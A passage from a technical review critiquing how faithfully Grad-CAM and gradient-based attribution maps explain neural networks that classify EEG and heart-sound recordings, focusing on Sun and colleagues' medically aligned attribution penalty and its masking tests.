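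Removing fixed bands avoids both of these biases. The same rows are missing from every recording, so the gap carries no information about the class, and the map's smoothness doesn't affect which rows the tester removes. With five bands, a full test takes only five more training runs, or 25 if each is done five times, but it still tests new networks rather than the original. Blanking out random bands while training the original network takes less computation. The network then learns from recordings with gaps, so one training run is enough for every later test. This helps only if people will use the network trained this way.

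### A version for medical signals

Five equal bands would be too coarse for brain waves. On a spectrogram from 0 to 50 Hz, each would span 10 Hz, and the lowest would contain delta, theta and the start of alpha. The traditional bands have unequal widths, so removing a wider one takes out more of the signal. Slices of 2 Hz would make the comparison fairer and wouldn't depend on where an author sets the boundary between theta and alpha.

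Each frequency band tested should have a control of similar energy. Instead of setting the band to zero, the tester could replace it with the same band from a randomly chosen recording of another person. The band would then have a realistic strength but carry no information about this patient. Averaging over several donors would reduce the effect of an unusual one. The combination of bands may still be unfamiliar to the network, for instance if strong theta from REM sleep appears alongside tense muscles.

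The tester should also keep the sign of the change in score. In the earlier REM example, removing theta lowers the score by 20 and removing delta raises it by 18. The changes are nearly equal in size, but theta is evidence for REM sleep and delta is evidence against it. The tester should compare Grad-CAM only with the decreases in score.

Removing one frequency band may not remove all the information about a rhythm. A 10 Hz wave that isn't a perfect sine also has energy at 20 Hz, so a network could still detect alpha activity after the alpha band is gone. Removing the bands around 10 Hz and 20 Hz together would reveal this.

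Repeated segments from one patient are not independent evidence, so the analysis should average within each patient before comparing patients. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) instead averaged maps over groups of autistic and typically developing people. It removed features in the order given by each group's average map, retrained the networks, and compared the results with those from random removal. An average map can hide a patient whose network output depends on a different band, as the overall figure of 0.536 hides the result for ToyTrain.

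## Heart sounds: training a network so that its explanations match medical knowledge

A heartbeat makes two main sounds, S1 and S2, as the heart's valves close. Most of their energy lies below about 150 Hz. Turbulent blood flow adds murmurs, mainly at 200 to 600 Hz, either between S1 and S2 (systole) or between S2 and the next S1 (diastole). Cardiology therefore provides definite expectations about the times and frequencies at which a Grad-CAM map of a heart recording should be warm. Two studies checked the maps of already trained networks against such expectations, and another built them into the training.

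### Two comparisons with cardiology

In *Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?*, Alrabie and Barnawi (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps with phases of the heartbeat that medical experts had marked by hand. They adapted six pretrained image classifiers to spectrograms of single heartbeats, which were normal or had a systolic murmur, a diastolic murmur or both. For each network, they took ten correctly classified heartbeats per class, drew a box around the warm region of each map and calculated the box's intersection over union with the marked phase.

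ResNet50's overlap averaged 75.7% and rose to 82.0% after Alrabie and Barnawi added an attention module, which lets a network weight each position using information from the others. VGG19 classified 93.9% of heartbeats correctly, but its overlap averaged only 66.9%. They conclude that VGG19 did not focus on medically meaningful areas.

That conclusion assumes that the maps are faithful, and they didn't check this by removing parts of the recordings. They also had no baseline like the average mask in the chest X-ray study. Each picture shows one heartbeat with its phases in the same order, so systole falls in roughly the same place every time, and a fixed box might overlap well without any network.

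The increase in overlap with attention is also ambiguous, since the network may have improved or its map may have become less faithful. Alrabie and Barnawi kept the pretrained weights frozen, so ResNet50's last feature maps were the same with and without the attention module, and only the weights that Grad-CAM gave them changed. The plain version pools these maps directly, so averaging the gradients does no harm. The attention module mixes positions before the pooling, so averaging can make the map less faithful.

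Pala and Pala (2026), in *Comparing Spectrogram Front-Ends for Abnormal Heart-Sound Detection with a Convolutional Neural Network*, compared three ways of making spectrograms from PhysioNet 2016, a public collection of 3,240 heart recordings labelled "normal" or "abnormal". With each, a small network detected about 95% of abnormal five-second clips. The Grad-CAM maps, averaged over many clips, peaked at the low frequencies of the heart sounds S1 and S2. Pala and Pala take this as reassurance that the network had not learned a shortcut such as a recording artefact.

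Pala and Pala's network also pools its last feature maps, so averaging the gradients isn't the problem. But S1 and S2 are usually the loudest parts of a heartbeat, and a map that only follows energy would peak there too. One of their spectrograms partly controls for this by rescaling each frequency according to its recent background level. The maps for this spectrogram gave less weight to high frequencies than the maps for the plain one. But heartbeats still stand out from the background after rescaling, and Pala and Pala didn't remove any frequency band. A stethoscope can also leave artefacts at low frequencies, so a map that peaks there doesn't rule out the shortcut they were worried about.

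### A penalty for unexpected attributions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-aligned frequency-domain explanations for heart sound classification*, divided the spectrogram into four frequency bands and set the share of attribution each should receive, based on medical expectations. During training, they penalised the network whenever its attributions differed from these shares.

| Band | Frequencies (Hz) | Expected content | Share, normal | Share, abnormal |
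|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25–175 | S1 and S2 | 70% | 15% |
| 2 | 175–390 | Early parts of murmurs | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 390–660 | Murmurs | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 660–1,000 | Noise | 0% | 0% |

They describe these shares as an approximate ranking of the bands, not as measurements of energy. Even so, the table conflicts with Pala and Pala's reading of the same collection. Pala and Pala were reassured when the map for an abnormal recording peaked at S1 and S2, but Sun and colleagues would penalise such a map.

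The attribution method is gradient × input, not Grad-CAM. It gives a separate value for each of the spectrogram's 128 frequency bins, whereas a Grad-CAM map from the last layer of this ResNet-18 would normally have only four cells along the frequency axis.

For each training recording $X$, Sun and colleagues take the score $y^c$ of the correct class and compute

$$A=\left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X}\odot X\right|$$

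They add up $A$ over time and within each band, then divide by the total to get the band's share $p_k$. With $\pi_k$ for the expected share, the mismatch is

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{4}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{\pi_k+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, if they are identical. Training then minimises

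$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda D$$

averaged over the recordings in each batch. The first term penalises wrong classifications, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the medical expectation.

Because the penalty uses the absolute value, a band that strongly lowers the score for the correct class counts as much as one that raises it equally strongly. The penalised network could therefore match the expected shares even if it used murmur frequencies as evidence of a healthy heart.

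On PhysioNet 2016, Sun and colleagues trained on 2,916 recordings and tested on the other 324. The ordinary network was 92.9% accurate and the penalised one 94.1%, a difference of four recordings that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.39). They also chose $\lambda$ from five values using the same 324 recordings, which slightly favours the penalised network.

On a separate test set from CirCor DigiScope, a collection recorded mainly from children and young people, the penalty raised accuracy from 56.0% to 60.4%, a significant difference, but the penalised network still missed 73% of the abnormal recordings. With two other types of network on PhysioNet, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The penalty therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is mixed.

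### What the mismatch measures

The mismatch fell much more clearly than the accuracy rose. Sun and colleagues also report cosine similarity, where a higher value means closer agreement with the expected shares.

| Recordings | Mismatch, ordinary | Mismatch, penalised | Cosine, ordinary | Cosine, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet, normal | 1.85 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| PhysioNet, abnormal | 3.59 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
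| CirCor, normal | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| CirCor, abnormal | 1.17 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

With the penalty, the mismatch for abnormal PhysioNet recordings fell to about a tenth of its former value, but the cosine similarity barely changed. For normal CirCor recordings, only one of the two measures improved.

The zero in the top band explains most of this. If a network places 20% of its attribution there, that band alone adds

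$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.00000001}\approx3.4$$

to the mismatch. Compare two invented networks on an abnormal recording:

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 15% | 35% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Network A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Network B | 12% | 28% | 40% | 20% | 3.18 |

Network A's attribution ranks the three informative bands in reverse order. Network B divides its attribution among them exactly as a cardiologist would want, apart from the 20% it places on noise, yet its mismatch is about four times Network A's. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001, Network B's mismatch would be 1.34. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on a constant that has no medical meaning.

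By the same arithmetic, an ordinary network with about 22% of its attribution in the top band would score 3.59 even if the rest followed the expected shares. The drop to 0.34 shows that almost none of the penalised network's attribution remains in the top band (at most 2.5% on average), but it gives little information about the other three bands.

Sun and colleagues' own check shows the problem. They scored the networks against a deliberately wrong expectation, which gives Band 1 the largest share for abnormal recordings. The ordinary network's mismatch was about 3.6 against both the right and wrong expectations. The penalised network matched the wrong expectation better than the right one, with a mismatch of about 0.17 compared with 0.34.

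They explain that the wrong expectation also assigns almost nothing to the top band, so the low score comes from avoiding noise, not from matching wrong medical logic. They add that the penalised network's attribution for abnormal recordings does shift to Bands 2 and 3.

This explains why the penalised network scores so much lower than the ordinary one, but not why 0.17 is lower than 0.34. If the top band's expected share is zero in both cases, attribution in that band adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference must come from the lower three bands. In those bands, the penalised network is closer to the wrong expectation than to the right one.

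For abnormal PhysioNet recordings, the penalised network's reported average attribution was about 40% in Band 2 and 20% in Band 3. Since the top band has almost none, Band 1 must have nearly 40%. The medical expectation was 15% for Band 1 and 50% for Band 3. The training kept attribution out of the noise band but did not concentrate it on the murmur frequencies.

The shares also depend on the units of energy, because the input is a logarithm. Suppose two bands have energies of 1 and 0.01 and equal gradients. Their natural logarithms are 0 and −4.6, so gradient × input assigns the whole share to the quieter band. If the unit is 100 times smaller, the energies become 100 and 1, the logarithms become 4.6 and 0, and the whole share goes to the louder band. A network with adjusted constants could give identical outputs in both cases. Sun and colleagues rescale the loudness of each recording but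 don't mention standardising the spectrogram afterwards, so its zero point may be arbitrary. A fixed baseline, such as the average spectrogram of the training recordings, would at least give the shares a definite meaning.

### Removing the upper bands

Sun and colleagues also tested the networks' behaviour by masking Bands 3 and 4 in the PhysioNet test recordings, leaving only frequencies up to about 390 Hz. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal recordings that a network detects, and specificity is the share of normal recordings that it classifies as normal.

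| Network | Input | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All bands | 78.2% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary | Bands 1 and 2 | 16.4% | 99.6% |
| Penalised | All bands | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| Penalised | Bands 1 and 2 | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The percentages imply 55 abnormal recordings. The ordinary network detected 43 of them with all the bands and 9 without the upper two. For the penalised network, the number detected fell from 48 to 43.

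The masking result is the best evidence in the study that the penalty changed what the network uses. A penalty on gradients could lower a band's attribution while the network still depends on that band, as in the earlier example of a score that levels off. If that had happened in the PhysioNet network, removing the upper bands would still have hurt its performance badly. The masking test doesn't use gradients or the medical expectation, so it could easily have contradicted the attribution result.

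However, the test doesn't show that the network now detects murmurs as a cardiologist would. Band 3 was supposed to supply half the attribution for abnormal recordings. A network that depended on it that heavily should have lost more than five detections when the mask removed the band. The network may instead use the parts of murmurs below 390 Hz, or changes in S1 and S2. Or it might use Band 3 when it is available but not need it.

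Since Sun and colleagues removed Bands 3 and 4 together, we also can't tell whether the ordinary network relied on murmurs or noise. Masking Band 4 alone would answer this. If the ordinary network then lost most of its detections, that would directly support the claim that it learned from noise. If it lost few, the penalty may have steered the new network away from useful murmur frequencies.

Alternatively, the mask may have lowered the ordinary network's "abnormal" score by a similar amount for every recording. With the upper bands removed, the network classified only ten of the 324 recordings as abnormal. It may still have ranked abnormal recordings above normal ones, and if so, a lower threshold would restore much of the sensitivity. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show whether the ranking was preserved. As with other removal tests, some of the effect may also come from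 the unfamiliar input, and a network trained to ignore the top band would be less affected by a gap there.

The CirCor results are much less favourable. On its validation recordings, masking the upper bands hardly affected the ordinary network, whose sensitivity rose from 30.6% to 34.4% while its specificity fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. The penalised network's sensitivity rose from 30.6% to 47.5%, but its specificity fell from 96.7% to 79.2%. Sun and colleagues cite the 47.5% as an advantage of their method. With masking, the penalised network detected 31 more abnormal recordings and raised 53 more false alarms, so its accuracy fell.

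The direction of the change is also odd. If energy at murmur frequencies were evidence of disease, removing it should make the network classify fewer recordings as abnormal. The penalised network classified more of them as abnormal, as if the upper bands had been evidence of health. The penalty can't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the sign of the attribution. The mask might also be responsible, if the value it fills in represents a loud sound rather than silence.

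### Does the medical content matter?

Any penalty that restrains a network during training can reduce overfitting, in which the network learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new recordings. To check whether this explained their results, Sun and colleagues trained another network with a non-medical penalty on the size of its internal features. On PhysioNet, it reached 93.8% accuracy, classifying one fewer recording correctly than the medically penalised network, but it detected 44 of the 55 abnormal recordings, while the medically penalised network detected 48. On the CirCor validation set, it scored slightly higher, at 72.2% against 71.8%.

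So nearly all the gain in accuracy was possible without medical knowledge. Sun and colleagues didn't report a masking test for this network. If it also kept its sensitivity with the upper bands masked, the change in behaviour wouldn't depend on medical knowledge either.

They also didn't train a network towards the wrong expectation, as far as the article describes. They would need to do so to learn whether the correct medical content improves a network, because the check above changed only the expectation they used to score the finished networks.

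Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran that kind of control on networks that answer questions about photographs. These networks often guess the answer from the question's wording. *Taking a HINT* (2019) proposes to remedy this by training a network's gradients to be largest in the image regions that people consider important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant regions, and again with random ones. The common answers in the test set differed from those in the training set, so guessing from the wording didn't help.

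| Training | Accuracy on training set | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Regions people chose | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Fixed random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% |

All three kinds of guidance raised test accuracy by about eight points, and the small differences weren't statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the guidance interfered with training and so made the networks unlearn which answers were common. They obtained 48.9% without using any regions, by adding a penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero on just 1% of the training examples.

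The human-chosen regions did affect the attributions. Networks trained on them were better than the other versions at placing their largest gradients in relevant regions, but only about 30% of their correct answers met the researchers' standard for this. A penalty can therefore move explanations towards what people expect and also improve accuracy, even when the two effects are unrelated.

Given the result from Shrestha and colleagues, better accuracy after training on explanations can't count as evidence that the medical knowledge was responsible. Their result doesn't prove that the same happened with heart sounds, because the tasks are very different and the masking test on PhysioNet showed a change in behaviour for which they have no comparable result.

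### What agreement is worth after training for it

If a network wasn't trained to agree with medical knowledge, agreement is some evidence that it reasons as a doctor would, as it was for the sleep network. But if training rewarded agreement, we should expect it however the network reasons, and a low mismatch mainly shows that the training achieved its numerical goal.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar gap in brain scans. They trained a network to classify tumour types so that flipping or cropping an image would change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Their training didn't use the outlines of the tumours, but the share of the map inside the outlines still rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. The removal tests didn't consistently show that the maps had become more faithful.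 The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third test, which removes whole regions, gave 0.57 for both networks.

*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) showed that a network can be altered so that its Grad-CAM maps change while its accuracy stays almost the same. Good accuracy and a satisfactory explanation, even together, therefore don't establish what a network uses to make its predictions. Nothing suggests that the maps from Sun and colleagues' network are misleading in this way.

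This weakens Sun and colleagues' proposal to use the mismatch as a "clinical consistency score", with which a doctor would put more trust in predictions with a low mismatch and further check those with a high one. During training, the correct label determines which expectation applies, but a doctor doesn't have that label and would have to use the network's prediction instead. If the network wrongly calls a sick patient healthy and its attribution lies in the low frequencies, the mismatch will be low and the doctor would put more trust in the wrong prediction.

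The score is useful only if wrong predictions have a higher mismatch than correct ones. Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison, although the penalised network made roughly 640 errors on the CirCor test set, which is enough for one.

Testing on recordings from a different source would help too. The PhysioNet recordings come from several clinical sources, but Sun and colleagues split them at random, so the test recordings share equipment and surroundings with the training recordings. Giordano, Costa and colleagues report in *Quantifying Domain Shift in 3D-CNNs for Heart-Sound-Based Pulmonary Hypertension Detection* that a heart-sound network had an AUROC of 0.89 on one dataset and 0.48, no better than guessing, on another. If the medical penalty discourages reliance on equipment noise, a penalised network should lose less accuracy than an ordinary one when it moves to a new hospital.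 A network trained towards the wrong expectation should lose more than one trained towards the right expectation, and measuring these losses requires no attribution map.
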